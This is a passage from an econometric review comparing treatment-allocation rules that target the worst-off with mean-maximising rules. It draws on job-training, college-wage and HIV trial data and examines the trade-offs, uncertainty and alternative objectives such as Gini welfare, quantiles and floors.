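| 0.8 | 9,146 (216) | 9,451 (209) | 9,552 (186) | 9,588 (185) | **9,662** (188) | 9,609 (179) |
| 1 | 15,773 (266) | 16,093 (261) | 16,232 (230) | 16,266 (231) | 16,404 (231) | **16,673** (227) |

The bottom quarter averages $453 under the mean-maximising rule, 14.6% less than the $531 it averages under the bottom-quarter rule. Switching to the bottom-quarter rule lowers the population average by 5.4%, from $16,673 to $15,773. By this measure, an agency that maximises the population mean when it should have targeted the bottom quarter causes almost three times the percentage loss of one that makes the opposite mistake.

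The bottom quarter's loss grows as the target widens, from 1.0% under the rule for the bottom 30% to 5.6%, 6.7%, 11.9% and finally 14.6%. If an agency uses the bottom-quarter rule but is interested in a larger share, the loss is 2.1% for the bottom 30%, 4.6% for the bottom 40%, and between 5.3% and 5.5% for every larger share.

Fan and colleagues conclude that policymakers who want greater equality should choose a small share, such as 0.25 or 0.3, because the loss from doing so never exceeds 5.5%. The more flexible rules give nearly the same result, with 16.7% for the bottom quarter and 5.2% for the population. They barely improve on the linear rules, raising the best average by $15 for the bottom quarter and $5 for the population.

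### The same comparison in dollars

The two percentages are of very different averages. For the bottom quarter, 14.6% of the $531 average is $78 per person, while for the whole population, 5.4% of the $16,673 average is $900 per person.

If 1,000 people apply and the agency switches from the mean-maximising rule to the bottom-quarter rule, the 250 lowest earners gain $19,500 in total. Total earnings fall by $900,000, so the other 750 applicants lose $919,500, or about $1,226 each. They lose about $47 for every dollar that the bottom quarter gains. With the more flexible rules, they lose about $39.

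In the job-training experiment, the welfare loss per person from targeting too narrowly is more than ten times the loss from targeting too broadly, the reverse of the ranking in the four-person example. Targeting too broadly looks worse only when the losses are expressed as percentages.

The percentage loss also depends on what it is measured against. Applicants would earn an average of $15,241 without any offers, so most of their earnings don't depend on the programme. The linear rule that maximises the mean adds $1,432 to that average, while the bottom-quarter rule adds $532 and so gives up 63% of the gain the programme could achieve for the population. For the bottom quarter, the bottom-quarter rule adds $154 and the mean-maximising rule adds $76, which gives up 51%. The bottom-quarter rule therefore has the larger percentage loss when losses are measured against the gains the programme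 can produce.

This weakens the case for choosing a small share by default. That advice is based on comparing percentage losses for groups whose average earnings differ by a factor of about 30. An agency that values every dollar equally would reject the advice, and an agency that cares only about the bottom quarter doesn't need it because it has already chosen its share.

### Who gains and who loses along the distribution

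The published averages also show where in the distribution the money goes. The average in each band is the rise of the generalised Lorenz curve across it, divided by the band's width. For the band from 25% to 30% under the bottom-quarter rule, the calculation is (0.3 × 899 − 0.25 × 531) / 0.05 = $2,739. Repeating it for the other bands gives the following:

| Rank in the earnings distribution | No offers | Bottom-quarter rule | Mean-maximising rule | Difference between the two rules |
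|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | $377 | $531 | $453 | +$78 |
| 25–30% | $2,291 | $2,739 | $2,793 | −$54 |
| 30–40% | $4,504 | $5,083 | $5,327 | −$244 |
| 40–50% | $8,313 | $8,875 | $9,444 | −$569 |
| 50–80% | $18,157 | $18,838 | $19,857 | −$1,019 |
| 80–100% | $41,517 | $42,281 | $44,929 | −$2,648 |

The table's figures are calculated from rounded estimates. Rounding alone can change a figure in the narrowest band by about $5, and sampling error can change all of them by much more. A band may contain different people under different rules, so the table compares positions in the distribution and doesn't show how individuals fare.

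On these estimates, the benefit of the bottom-quarter rule stops at the 25th percentile. People just above it, who averaged less than $100 a month, do slightly worse than under the mean-maximising rule. An agency concerned about the bottom 40% should therefore prefer the mean-maximising rule, under which that group averages $1,964, compared with $1,945 under the bottom-quarter rule. If the difference is spread evenly within each band, the two rules give the same average for about the bottom 37%.

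Under the bottom-quarter rule, the top fifth loses $2,648 per person, which accounts for 58% of the upper three-quarters' total loss. Every band still does better under this rule than with no offers at all, so the upper bands lose only part of the benefit they could have had from the programme. Individuals within a band could still be harmed.

An agency that cares about percentage changes in earnings would find the two rules almost equally good. The bottom quarter's average is 17% higher under the rule that targets it, while the averages of the other bands, which contain three times as many people, are between 2% and 6% lower. If welfare is the logarithm of each band's average earnings, so that a doubling is worth the same at every level, the gains and losses cancel almost exactly. But using band averages leaves out differences within bands, and the logarithm is undefined for people who earned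 nothing.

### Intermediate targets and the price of an offer

Fan and colleagues recommend shares of both 0.25 and 0.3, but the two rules have very different costs. The table compares each worst-off rule with the mean-maximising rule. The last column also includes the savings from the worst-off rules' fewer offers, at the $774 per offer that Kitagawa and Tetenov use.

| Rule for | Gain per person in the bottom quarter | Fall in the population average | Dollars lost above per dollar gained in the bottom quarter | Fall in the population average after savings on offers |
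|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 25% | $78 | $900 | $47 | $427 |
| Bottom 30% | $72 | $580 | $33 | $233 |
| Bottom 40% | $48 | $441 | $38 | $337 |
| Bottom 50% | $42 | $407 | $40 | $310 |
| Bottom 80% | $14 | $269 | $78 | $199 |

The rule for the bottom 30% gives the bottom quarter $72 of the possible $78 and costs the population $320 less per person than the bottom-quarter rule. Even an agency that cares mostly about the bottom quarter might accept that trade-off. Of the five rules, the one for the bottom 80% costs the population the most per dollar gained at the bottom. Its population average ($16,404) is also lower than the average from offering training to everyone ($16,520).

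Counting the price of services roughly halves the cost of the bottom-quarter rule, because that rule makes offers to 35% of applicants instead of 96%. The figures in the last column are minimums, because once offers cost money, the mean-maximising rule is no longer the best for the population, and the worst-off rules should be compared with the rule that is best.

The rule that Kitagawa and Tetenov learned after subtracting $774 per offer may be closer to the worst-off rules than the one in the table. According to *Stochastic Treatment Choice with Empirical Welfare Updating*, it selects essentially everyone with previous earnings of about $5,000 or less, regardless of schooling. Subtracting the cost of offers thus moves even a mean-maximising agency towards applicants with low past earnings. The $774 is an average, and *PAC-Bayesian Treatment Allocation Under Budget Constraints* (2022) notes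 that costs varied from person to person and that exact figures don't exist. It assigns a cost of zero to applicants who received no hours of service.

### How far chance could explain the gap

The case for the bottom-quarter rule over the mean-maximising one depends entirely on the $78 gap between two averages, which have standard errors of $47 and $41. If their errors were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about $62, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance.

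Both estimates use the same applicants, so their errors aren't independent. If the errors are positively correlated, the estimate of the gap is more precise than it would be if they were independent. The correlation would have to be about 0.6 for the gap to pass the usual test of 1.96 standard errors. Qi doesn't report the correlation, but the two rules agree on fewer than 40% of applicants, so a correlation that high seems unlikely.

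The $531 is probably also too high, because Fan and colleagues chose the rule and estimated its average from the same data. The $453 doesn't have this problem, because they chose the mean-maximising rule on a different criterion. In the synthetic population, this upward bias was $44 with 10,000 applicants. Estimates there also varied about twice as much as the real data's standard error suggests, so the real bias is plausibly about $20 to $50. That would remove between a quarter and two-thirds of the gap between the two figures.

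Fan and colleagues' more cautious interval for the bottom quarter's best attainable average runs from $146 to $915, which includes both the $453 under the mean-maximising rule and the $377 with no offers. The interval shows that the data provide little information about the bottom quarter if near-ties are common, although it does not test the difference between two rules.

The evidence for the population's loss is stronger. If the errors are independent, the $900 gap has a standard error of about $350, so it is more than 2.5 standard errors from zero. The same upward bias inflates this gap, but not the estimate for offering training to everyone, which is still $747 above the estimate for the bottom-quarter rule. An agency that adopts the bottom-quarter rule therefore accepts a fairly well-established loss for a much less certain benefit.

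The size of that cost is uncertain. The cautious interval for the best population average is $15,755 to $17,590, which only just includes the $15,773 under the bottom-quarter rule. The total benefit of the best rule is also uncertain, and so is the part of it that a worst-off rule gives up. *Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2025), which re-analyses the same data, cites Kitagawa and Tetenov's confidence interval of $464 to $1,896 for what their linear rule adds to average earnings.

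The synthetic population offers a rough check. Its true averages imply that the upper three-quarters give up about $14 for every dollar that the bottom quarter gains, compared with $47 in the real data. The synthetic bottom quarter earns about twice as much as the real one, so $14 is no better than $47 as an estimate for JTPA. The difference suggests that neither figure is a safe guide to other programmes.

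Qi lists testing whether one rule is better than another as future work. Such a test would directly estimate the error in the $78, including the correlation that the published tables leave out. The choice of outcome and treatment measures also matters. Using the same experiment, Burgh and Melo measure log earnings instead of dollars and actual enrolment instead of offers, and they find almost no difference between the mean-maximising and worst-off rules.

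## When helping the worst-off costs little or nothing

In their JTPA application, Burgh and Melo use data on 9,872 adults to study who should enrol in the programme. They replace each person's outcome with the average log earnings (a difference of 0.01 is about 1%) predicted for people with the same characteristics, including sex, race, age, marital status, recent work and whether they finished high school. On these estimates, enrolling would raise the earnings of only 22.1% of the adults.

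Burgh and Melo first let the agency enrol up to half of the adults. The mean-maximising rule and the rules for the bottom 50%, 25% and 10% then all select the same people, the 22.1% who gain, and leave the remaining places empty. The efficiency cost and the loss from targeting the wrong share are therefore both zero.

### When nobody has to be passed over

When the objective uses predicted averages and there are enough places for everyone who would gain from treatment, treating exactly those people is best whatever the data and whatever worst-off share the rule targets. Burgh and Melo point out that this holds for any objective that never falls when someone's outcome rises.

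An agency can therefore rule out a conflict before it optimises anything, by counting the people with positive predicted gains and checking that it has a place for each of them and a rule that can identify them. But this works only if the agency judges outcomes by predicted averages.

With places for only 10% of the adults, the agency has to turn away people who would gain. The mean-maximising rule and the bottom-quarter rule assign 8.0% of the adults differently, so if both fill every place, four places in ten go to different people. Yet switching to the bottom-quarter rule raises the bottom quarter's average only from 8.5515 to 8.5568, or about $28 on earnings of $5,200 over 30 months, and lowers the population average by 0.004. Burgh and Melo give no standard errors, and differences this small could easily be noise.

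The bottom quarter also averages exactly 8.5568 when half the adults can enrol. The smaller programme already raises the bottom quarter's average as far as enrolment can. Enrolling the other people who gain would raise the population average but not the bottom quarter's.

### Rationing college places

Rationing matters more in Burgh and Melo's other application. Card (1995), in *Using Geographic Variation in College Proximity to Estimate the Return to Schooling*, found that men who grew up near a college had more education and higher earnings than other men. Burgh and Melo use data on 3,010 of these men, with log hourly wages in 1976 as the outcome and completing college as the treatment. The planner can subsidise college for at most half of them. Since 96% have positive estimated gains, nearly half the men would gain from college but can't be subsidised.

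| Rule for | Average, everyone | Average, bottom quarter | Black men treated | Other men treated | Southerners treated | Non-southerners treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.888 | 6.277 | 83.2% | 39.9% | 56.0% | 45.9% |
| Bottom 50% | 6.820 | 6.445 | 99.4% | 34.9% | 80.5% | 29.4% |
| Bottom 25% | 6.812 | 6.448 | 99.9% | 34.8% | 78.8% | 30.5% |
| Bottom 10% | 6.804 | 6.445 | 100% | 34.8% | 80.6% | 29.3% |

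Compared with the mean-maximising rule, the bottom-quarter rule raises the bottom quarter's average by 0.171, or about 19% in wages. It lowers the population average by 0.076, or about 7%, and the average of the upper three-quarters by 0.158.

That loss is moderate compared with what college adds. Burgh and Melo's group averages imply that the men would average about 6.37 without college. The mean-maximising rule adds about 0.52 to that average and the bottom-quarter rule about 0.44, so a planner who uses the bottom-quarter rule gives up about 15% of the possible gain. In Fan and colleagues' JTPA estimates, the figure was 63%.

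Part of the reason is that the logarithm counts a 10% rise the same at every wage, so even the rule that maximises the mean tends to favour low earners. A rule that maximised average wages in dollars would tend to favour high earners, and replacing it with a worst-off rule might cause a larger loss.

Targeting the wrong share makes little difference here, as long as the share is small. The rules for the bottom half and the bottom tenth both leave the bottom quarter within 0.003 of its best attainable average. A planner who can't decide between them might as well use the rule for the bottom half, which has the smallest efficiency loss of the three.

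The bottom-quarter rule assigns nearly all the Black men to college, although race isn't part of its objective. Black men have lower predicted wages without college (6.02 against 6.48) and larger estimated gains (1.08 against 0.62). Burgh and Melo emphasise this shift, but the shift towards southerners is larger, with a net gain of about 280 places compared with about 120 for Black men. The rule can also use race directly, which many real agencies may not do.

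### Gains, starting points and the size of the conflict

Burgh and Melo explain the contrast between the two applications with statistics that an agency can compute before it designs a rule.

| | College | JTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a positive estimated gain | 96% | 22% |
| 90th percentile of the gain, ignoring its sign | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| Standard deviation of baseline outcomes | 0.24 | 0.40 |
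| Correlation of gain and baseline outcome | −0.33 | −0.16 |
| Rise in the bottom quarter's average under its own rule | 0.171 | 0.005 |

The last row compares the bottom-quarter rule with the mean-maximising one, at a 50% budget for college and a 10% budget for JTPA.

In the college data, a large gain is five times the standard deviation of baseline outcomes, so college can lift a man from the bottom of the distribution to the top. In JTPA, a large effect is only about as big as that standard deviation, and even this overstates how much the programme can help. The average gain is −0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so if gains are roughly bell-shaped, nearly all effects as large as 0.43 are losses. Most of the positive gains are below 0.2, too small to much change who is at the bottom.

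The correlation is harder to interpret. Burgh and Melo argue that a negative correlation gives a worst-off rule more scope to help, because the people who can benefit from treatment are then the worst off. But if the people who start lowest gain most, the mean-maximising rule selects them too. Suppose the agency has two places for the same four people, whose baseline outcomes of 2, 4, 10 and 20 are now predicted averages.

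| Gains of the four people | Correlation with baseline | Mean-maximising rule treats | Bottom-half rule treats | Rise in the bottom half's average | Fall in the population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | −0.96 | First, second | First, second | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 4, 6, 5 | −0.42 | First, third | First, second | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.96 | Third, fourth | First, second | 2.5 | 1 |
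| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.96 | Third, fourth | First, second | 0.25 | 0.1 |

When baseline outcomes and gains from treatment have a strong negative correlation, helping the worst-off does not conflict with maximising the mean. A conflict appears once some better-off people gain more than some poor ones, and it is worse when gains rise with the baseline, as in Burgh and Melo's simulated population. So the negative correlation in the college data explains the moderate cost better than it explains the conflict. The mean-maximising rule already treats 83% of Black men. A more direct check would be to count the people below the cutoff who would gain from treatment but whom the mean-maximising rule leaves out.

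The last two rows differ only in the size of the gains. Gains a tenth as large lead to the same choices, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the cost. Gains can also shrink over time. GAO (1996), the audit office of the US Congress, found that JTPA had some positive effects in the first years after training but no significant effect on earnings or employment after five years. If everyone's gains fade, who got the places matters less over time.

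### Why the two JTPA results differ

Using the same experiment, Fan and colleagues found that the bottom quarter's average is 14.6% lower under the mean-maximising rule than under the rule that targets that quarter. The two studies differ in almost every analytical choice.

| | Fan and colleagues | Burgh and Melo |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Earnings in dollars | Log earnings |
| Who counts as worst-off | Individuals with the lowest earnings | People with the lowest predicted averages |
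| Treatment | Offer of services | Actual enrolment |
| Rules allowed | Linear scores in schooling and past earnings | Any set of people, using demographic data and recent work |
| Places | Unlimited | 50% or 10% of adults |
| Bottom quarter's loss under the mean-maximising rule | 14.6% | None, or about 0.5% |

With the 50% budget, the results can't contradict each other because Burgh and Melo's set-up rules out a conflict. Fan and colleagues also had places for everyone, but they count individual outcomes, so their bottom-quarter rule avoids offers that raise a group's average earnings while leaving some of its members with less. The spread of individual outcomes is a likelier explanation for the conflict than the crudeness of a linear score, because more flexible scores gave almost the same losses. The rest may be due to chance, since the 14.6% has a wide margin of error.

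The two bottom quarters also contain very different people. Fan and colleagues' bottom quarter averages about $500 over 30 months, or about 3% of the population average. Burgh and Melo's averages about $5,200, or 59% of the population average. It consists of people whose characteristics are associated with low earnings, including many who did fairly well. A man with a good work record who lost his job and earned almost nothing could be in the first group but not the second.

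In Burgh and Melo's simulation, untreated outcomes depend on a socioeconomic index plus luck with a standard deviation of 0.8. The bottom quarter averages 1.25 if the analyst uses predicted outcomes and about 0.74 if she uses individual ones.

They also give a lower limit, which they admit is conservative, on the best attainable average of individual outcomes among the worst-off. For JTPA, the limit is too low to be useful. With earnings of up to $160,000, it is at least 24 below the bottom quarter's 8.557 in log earnings, which corresponds to an income of far less than a cent.

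Taking logarithms probably removed many of the poorest people, because zero has no logarithm and a large portion of participants had no income, as *More Powerful Multiple Testing in Randomized Experiments with Non-Compliance* (2016) notes. The usual JTPA sample, as in *Estimation of Complier Expected Shortfall Treatment Effects with a Binary Instrumental Variable* (2023), has 5,102 men and 6,102 women, 1,332 more people than Burgh and Melo have. If the missing 12% earned nothing, they would make up almost half of the full sample's bottom quarter. Leaving them out would also hide any success the programme had in getting people into work, and it would weaken the randomisation by selecting people on an outcome that the programme may have changed.

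An analyst could narrow down the explanation without new data. The experiment randomised offers, so she could predict each group's average earnings in dollars with and without an offer, then compare rules based on those averages with rules based on individual earnings.

### How reliable the estimated gains are

Men choose whether to finish college, so those who finish probably differ from those who don't in unmeasured ways that also affect wages. Burgh and Melo therefore use whether a man's home county has a four-year college as an instrument. They estimate each man's probability of finishing college and see how average wages change as that probability rises. If average wages rise as the probability goes from 40% to 41%, the increase reflects the gain to men who are only just willing to finish at that probability. Repeating this at every probability gives a curve of marginal treatment effects,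 ordered from the men most willing to finish to the least. The curve slopes down, so the men most willing to finish college gain the most from it.

But a nearby college barely predicts who finishes a degree. The F statistic for the instrument is about 3.9, and econometricians usually want at least 10. Burgh and Melo set the level of the curve to match an estimated return of 1.39 log points, which would mean that a degree quadruples a man's wage. The usual estimate from the same data is about 13% for each year of schooling, or roughly 0.5 log points for four years. One likely reason is that a nearby college also leads some men to study for a year or two without finishing, and Burgh and Melo's method credits their higher wages to completed degrees.

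Whether the rules conflict depends on the overall level of the gains. The average gain in the college data is about 0.73. If the whole curve moved down by 0.86, to match a return of 0.53 instead of 1.39, the average gain would be slightly negative. The 50% budget might then cover everyone who gains, in which case the conflict would disappear, as it does in JTPA.

Burgh and Melo also read each man's gain off the curve at his own probability of finishing college. A man with a 10% probability is assigned the gain of a man who is keen on college, although he is more likely to be reluctant. Their theory requires the average over the whole curve, which Sasaki and Ura (2020) use in *Welfare Analysis via Marginal Treatment Effects*. If men with low wages are also less likely to finish college, the shortcut exaggerates their gains and makes the correlation between gains and baselines look more negative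 than it is. Card found that the benefits of a nearby college went mostly to men with poorly educated parents, which gives some independent support for the direction of the pattern, though not its size.

To show the effect of ignoring self-selection, Burgh and Melo add a planner who assumes unconfoundedness. The two planners largely agree on who is badly off, with a correlation of 0.88 between their baseline estimates. But their estimated gains have a correlation of only 0.003, and their bottom-quarter rules differ for 25.8% of the men. Burgh and Melo attribute these differences to self-selection. However, the second planner ranks men by individual doubly robust scores, which include each man's own luck, so the correlation between the gains would be low even if both methods were right.

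The instrument in JTPA, a randomised offer, is strong. About 66% of adults with an offer enrolled, against 1.5% of those without one. But the data support the curve well only near 0% and 66%. A formula fills in the rest, including the effects on the third of adults who would turn down an offer. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022), which analyses the same experiment, notes that the data alone do not determine the effects of enrolment.

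The formula produces an average gain of −0.17, although Burgh and Melo's own estimate for people who enrol because of an offer is +0.116. They describe the negative gains as consistent with the modest effects in the original evaluation, but those effects were positive. Education Week (1994) reported that participation raised earnings over 30 months by 15% for women and 8% for men. *Estimations of the Local Conditional Tail Average Treatment Effect* (2021) finds that for women, the distribution of earnings with enrolment second-order dominates the one without it, even after allowing for self-selection. Average earnings among the worst-off of these women would then be at least as high with enrolment as without it, whatever share is counted as worst-off. For men, the finding does not hold after allowing for self-selection. Burgh and Melo's figures, by contrast, imply that only 24.9% of women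 gain. If more than 50% of adults actually gain, the agency would have to turn some of them away even with the larger budget, and the four rules might no longer agree.

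## Other objectives that favour the badly off, and what they cost

W_α gives everyone below the cutoff the same weight and everyone above it none. An agency that finds this too abrupt, or doesn't want to choose a share, can instead let the weights fall gradually from the poorest person to the richest, raise a single percentile, keep the average as its objective but set a minimum for the badly off, or seek fairness between named groups. These alternatives lead to different rules, and in the published applications they lower the population average by about 1% to 14%.

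### Weights that fall with rank

Kitagawa and Tetenov multiply each outcome by a weight that depends on the person's rank:

W(π) = ∫₀¹ F_π⁻¹(t) ω(t) dt, with ω(t) = (k − 1)(1 − t)^(k − 2)

The planner chooses k, and a higher k puts more weight on the lowest ranks. At k = 2 all weights are 1 and W is the population average. At k = 3 the weight falls in a straight line from 2 for the poorest person to 0 for the richest. W is then called Gini welfare because it equals the average outcome multiplied by one minus the Gini index, the most common measure of inequality.

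The formula for W gives the expected lowest outcome among k − 1 people drawn at random with replacement. Gini welfare is therefore the expected lower outcome of two people drawn this way, and k = 6 gives the expected lowest outcome among five.

For the four people with baseline outcomes of 2, 4, 10 and 20, the average outcome is 9 and Gini welfare is 5.25. Suppose the agency has one treatment, which would add 3, 4, 8 or 10 to their outcomes, respectively. Gini welfare would then be 6.44, 6.5, 6.75 or 5.88, so the agency would treat the third person, who is the second richest. With k = 6, it would treat the poorest instead.

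Fan and colleagues show that these objectives are weighted averages of W_α over all values of α. For Gini welfare the formula is

W = 2 ∫₀¹ α W_α(π) dα

which is twice the area under the generalised Lorenz curve. Because the weight on W_α is proportional to α, large shares dominate. Only 6% of the total weight is on shares of a quarter or less, which explains why the third person gets the treatment. With k = 6, the figure is 37%.

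Gini welfare fully satisfies the transfer principle because its weights fall at every rank. W_α meets Kitagawa and Tetenov's formal conditions, which require only that weights never rise with rank, although Fan and colleagues place it outside that class of objectives because its weights are flat on each side of the cutoff. Kitagawa and Tetenov's upper bound on regret therefore applies to both objectives. The bound is proportional to the weight on the lowest rank, which is 1 for the population average, 2 for Gini welfare, 4 for the bottom quarter and 5 for k = 6. To get the same bound, an agency that targets the bottom quarter needs four times as much data as one that maximises Gini welfare.

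### The Gini rule in the job-training data

Kitagawa and Tetenov applied these objectives to the 9,223 JTPA applicants. The table shows the results for linear scores in schooling and past earnings.

| Rule | Average earnings | Gini welfare | Welfare at k = 6 | Applicants with an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offers | $15,311 | $6,769 | $1,561 | 0% |
| Offers to all | $16,487 | $7,423 | $1,786 | 100% |
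| Highest average | $16,670 | $7,528 | $1,820 | 96% |
| Highest Gini welfare | $16,489 | $7,537 | $1,839 | 78% |
| Highest welfare at k = 6 | $16,154 | $7,405 | $1,852 | 51% |

The Gini rule lowers average earnings by $181, or 1.1%, which is 13% of what the mean-maximising rule adds to the average. It raises Gini welfare by only $9, so an agency with Gini preferences would lose almost nothing by using the mean-maximising rule. The rule for k = 6 costs $516, or 3.1%, and raises the welfare measure it maximises by $32. It resembles Fan and colleagues' rule for the bottom 30%, which also makes offers to 51% of applicants and costs $580.

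The Gini rule does little for the poorest applicants. Kitagawa and Tetenov compared the earnings distributions under the Gini rule and the mean-maximising rule, using eligibility cut-offs instead of linear scores. The Gini rule's gain went to the middle of the distribution, with higher earnings between the 40th and 80th percentiles, while earnings above the 80th percentile were substantially higher under the mean-maximising rule. In Fan and colleagues' synthetic version of the data, both the Gini rule and the bottom-quarter rule raise low earnings and reduce high ones, but the bottom-quarter rule does both much more strongly.

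These figures treat offers as free. Kitagawa and Tetenov point out that once offers cost money, a rank-weighted objective also depends on who pays. If everyone pays an equal share, welfare falls by the cost per head. At $774 per offer, the cost is $743 per applicant under the mean-maximising rule and $604 under the Gini rule. The Gini rule's loss in average earnings then shrinks from $181 to $42, and its advantage in Gini welfare grows from $9 to $148. Saving money on offers is thus a better reason for the agency to choose the Gini rule than the agency's dislike of inequality. If people with an offer paid for their own training, low earners would pay more under a rule that favours them.

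The result also depends on who counts as the population. Kitagawa and Tetenov rank applicants only against each other, although they expect policymakers to care more about inequality in society as a whole. JTPA applicants were economically disadvantaged, so most would be in the lower part of a national ranking, where their weights would differ less. A Gini rule based on national ranks would probably be closer to the mean-maximising rule, and so would the rule that maximises W_α for the worst-off. The W_α rule would be identical to the mean-maximising rule if every applicant stayed below the national cutoff whatever the agency did.

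### Raising one percentile

*Quantile-Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) proposes choosing the rule that maximises a single quantile of the outcome distribution, F_π⁻¹(τ). With τ = 0.1, the agency makes the tenth percentile as high as possible. This objective is easy to explain, and a few very high incomes can't distort it.

The quantile objective, though, ignores how bad outcomes are below the chosen percentile. With τ = 0.5 and the same four people, the quantile is the second-lowest outcome, 4. If a rule would raise the second person from 4 to 5 and cut the first from 2 to 0, the quantile would rise to 5 and the agency would adopt the rule, even though the average of the bottom half would fall from 3 to 2.5. The quantile can also fall after a transfer to the poor. If the second person gives 0.5 to the first, it falls from 4 to 3.5, whereas W_α at α = 0.5 stays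 the same.

Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that Fan and colleagues later adapted for the simulation described earlier, in which treatment raises average outcomes for people with low X but widens the spread. Solving for the best threshold under each objective gives approximately the following:

| Objective | Treats X up to | Population average | Tenth percentile | Average of the bottom tenth |
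|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | 0.60 | 21.4 | 19.0 | 17.5 |
| Gini welfare | 0.41 | 21.3 | 19.3 | 18.4 |
| Tenth percentile | 0.30 | 21.2 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| Average of the bottom tenth | 0.17 | 20.9 | 19.3 | 18.8 |
| (Nobody treated) | 0 | 20.5 | 19.2 | 18.7 |

The rule for the tenth percentile raises that percentile by 0.2 compared with treating nobody, but the average of the bottom tenth does not change, because some outcomes below the percentile improve while the very worst decline by enough to cancel the gain. The rule also raises the population average by 0.7. An agency might still prefer it to the rule for the bottom tenth, which raises the population average by 0.3 less in exchange for a small improvement at the bottom.

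As with W_α, the choice of objective may not matter if, for every kind of person, one of the two options gives better outcomes at every percentile. Kitagawa and Tetenov show this for Gini welfare. *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) includes a simulation with two rounds of treatment in which one rule achieves the highest average and the highest value of every quantile.

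### The quantile rule in an HIV trial

Wang and colleagues applied their method to 562 HIV patients who had already taken the drug zidovudine. The trial had randomly assigned them to a second drug, didanosine, either alone or combined with zidovudine. The rules assign one of these two treatments based on a patient's weight and initial CD4 count. The outcome is the CD4 count after about 96 weeks.

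| Rule | Average | Median | First quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 403.9 | 331 | 219 |
| Highest median | 375.4 | 360 | 220 |
| Highest first quartile | 346.5 | 333 | 263 |
| Random assignment, as in the trial | 355 | 339.5 | 237 |

On these estimates, the rule for the first quartile raises that quartile by 44 cells (20%) compared with the mean-maximising rule, and lowers the average by 57 cells (14%). The average is then lower than under random assignment, so the whole gain in the average from matching drugs to patients is lost. However, the mean-maximising rule leaves the first quartile 18 cells lower than random assignment does.

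The sample is too small to support precise conclusions, and each rule's score on its own objective has the upward bias described earlier. In Wang and colleagues' simulations with 500 patients, for example, the estimated first quartile under the learned rule averaged 2.65, although no rule in the class could do better than 2.46.

The simulated population also shows the trade-off without sampling error. The rule for the first quartile raises that quartile from 2.28 to 2.46 and lowers the average by 5%, from 3.99 to 3.79. The rule for the tenth percentile raises that percentile from 0.55 to 1.55 and lowers the average by 14%.

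Learning the exact form of the rule takes a lot of data. Wang and colleagues prove that the error in the coefficients shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many patients. They show that the coefficients of a mean-maximising rule have the same problem. The error in the estimated quantile shrinks faster, with the square root of the sample size. Their method mainly uses linear scores, and *Successive classification learning for estimating quantile optimal treatment regimes* (2025) extends the approach to curved boundaries between treated and untreated patients.

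### A floor for the badly off

Instead of maximising a quantile, an agency can require it to reach a minimum. Fang, Wang and Wang, in *Fairness-Oriented Learning for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (2023), choose the rule that solves

maximise E[Y(π)] subject to F_π⁻¹(τ) ≥ q

The planner sets both the quantile level τ and the floor q. The constraint allows at most roughly a fraction τ of the population to fall below q. Like a poverty headcount, it does not depend on how far below q they are.

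In the HIV data, Fang and colleagues required the first quartile to be at least 230. The resulting rule has a first quartile of 232 and an average of 398.7, which raises the quartile by 13 cells and lowers the average by only 5 cells, or 1.3%. Switching to the quartile-maximising rule would raise the quartile by another 31 cells but lower the average by another 52, a much larger loss for each cell gained.

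But the floor of 230 is low, since random assignment gave a first quartile of 237. A rule can meet the floor and still leave patients at the first quartile worse off than random assignment would. Fang and colleagues justify 230 by noting that the risk of serious illness rises when the count falls below 200. However, the constraint allows up to a quarter of patients to be below 230, and many of them could be below 200. A planner worried about that threshold could set q to 200 and choose τ as the largest share of patients allowed below it.

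Fang and colleagues' simulations, which use the same model as Wang and colleagues', also show the average outcome falling further as the floor rises. The rule that maximises the mean has an average of 3.99 and a tenth percentile of 0.55. When the tenth percentile had to be at least 1.0, the rules learned from 500 patients had a true average of 3.86. A floor of 1.2 reduced it to 3.74. At the highest attainable tenth percentile, 1.55, the average is 3.44. The average therefore falls by about 0.3 per unit gained at the tenth percentile at first, and by about 0.9 per unit by the end.

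A floor can also be unattainable. In up to 11% of simulated trials with skewed outcomes and 500 patients, the search found no rule that met the floor. A rule that meets the floor in the sample may still miss it in the population. When the floor was 0.5 at the first quartile, the true first quartile under the learned rules averaged 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so roughly half of the rules probably fell below the floor.

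To make the search easier, Fang and colleagues let the rule assign each patient a probability of treatment that changes smoothly with the patient's characteristics. Two patients with the same characteristics can therefore get different drugs. The probabilities can be as close to 0 or 1 as the data support, so the method can come close to any linear rule that gives a definite answer. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that, for their rank-weighted objectives, some definite rule always does at least as well as any lottery if places are unlimited.

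### No point of the distribution worse than without treatment

An agency could replace the single floor with one at every quantile and require that

F_π⁻¹(t) ≥ F₀⁻¹(t) for every t between 0 and 1

where F₀⁻¹ describes outcomes when nobody is treated. Economists call this first-order dominance over no treatment. The planner doesn't have to pick a percentile or a minimum, and at least one rule always qualifies, since treating nobody meets the condition exactly.

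The loss in total welfare depends heavily on the treatment. In the JTPA estimates given earlier, average earnings in every band of the distribution are higher under the mean-maximising rule than with no offers. At that level of detail, imposing the condition does not reduce total welfare, though a finer comparison within the bottom quarter might reveal a violation.

In the simulation with the widening spread, the condition rules out treatment altogether. Treated people's outcomes have at least twice the standard deviation of untreated people's, so treating even a few people makes the most extreme bad outcomes worse. Treating nobody lowers the population average from 21.4 to 20.5, while the rule for the bottom tenth keeps nearly half of that 0.9. A condition that sounds like a modest safeguard can therefore lower the average more than an objective devoted to the worst-off, because it can rule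 out a policy over outcomes that hardly anyone experiences.

Even where the condition is reasonable in principle, an agency would struggle to verify it because a sample of a few thousand people contains very little information about the lowest 0.1% of outcomes. The agency would have to check a limited set of percentiles, and the result would depend on the lowest percentile it checked.

### The fairest rule on the Pareto frontier

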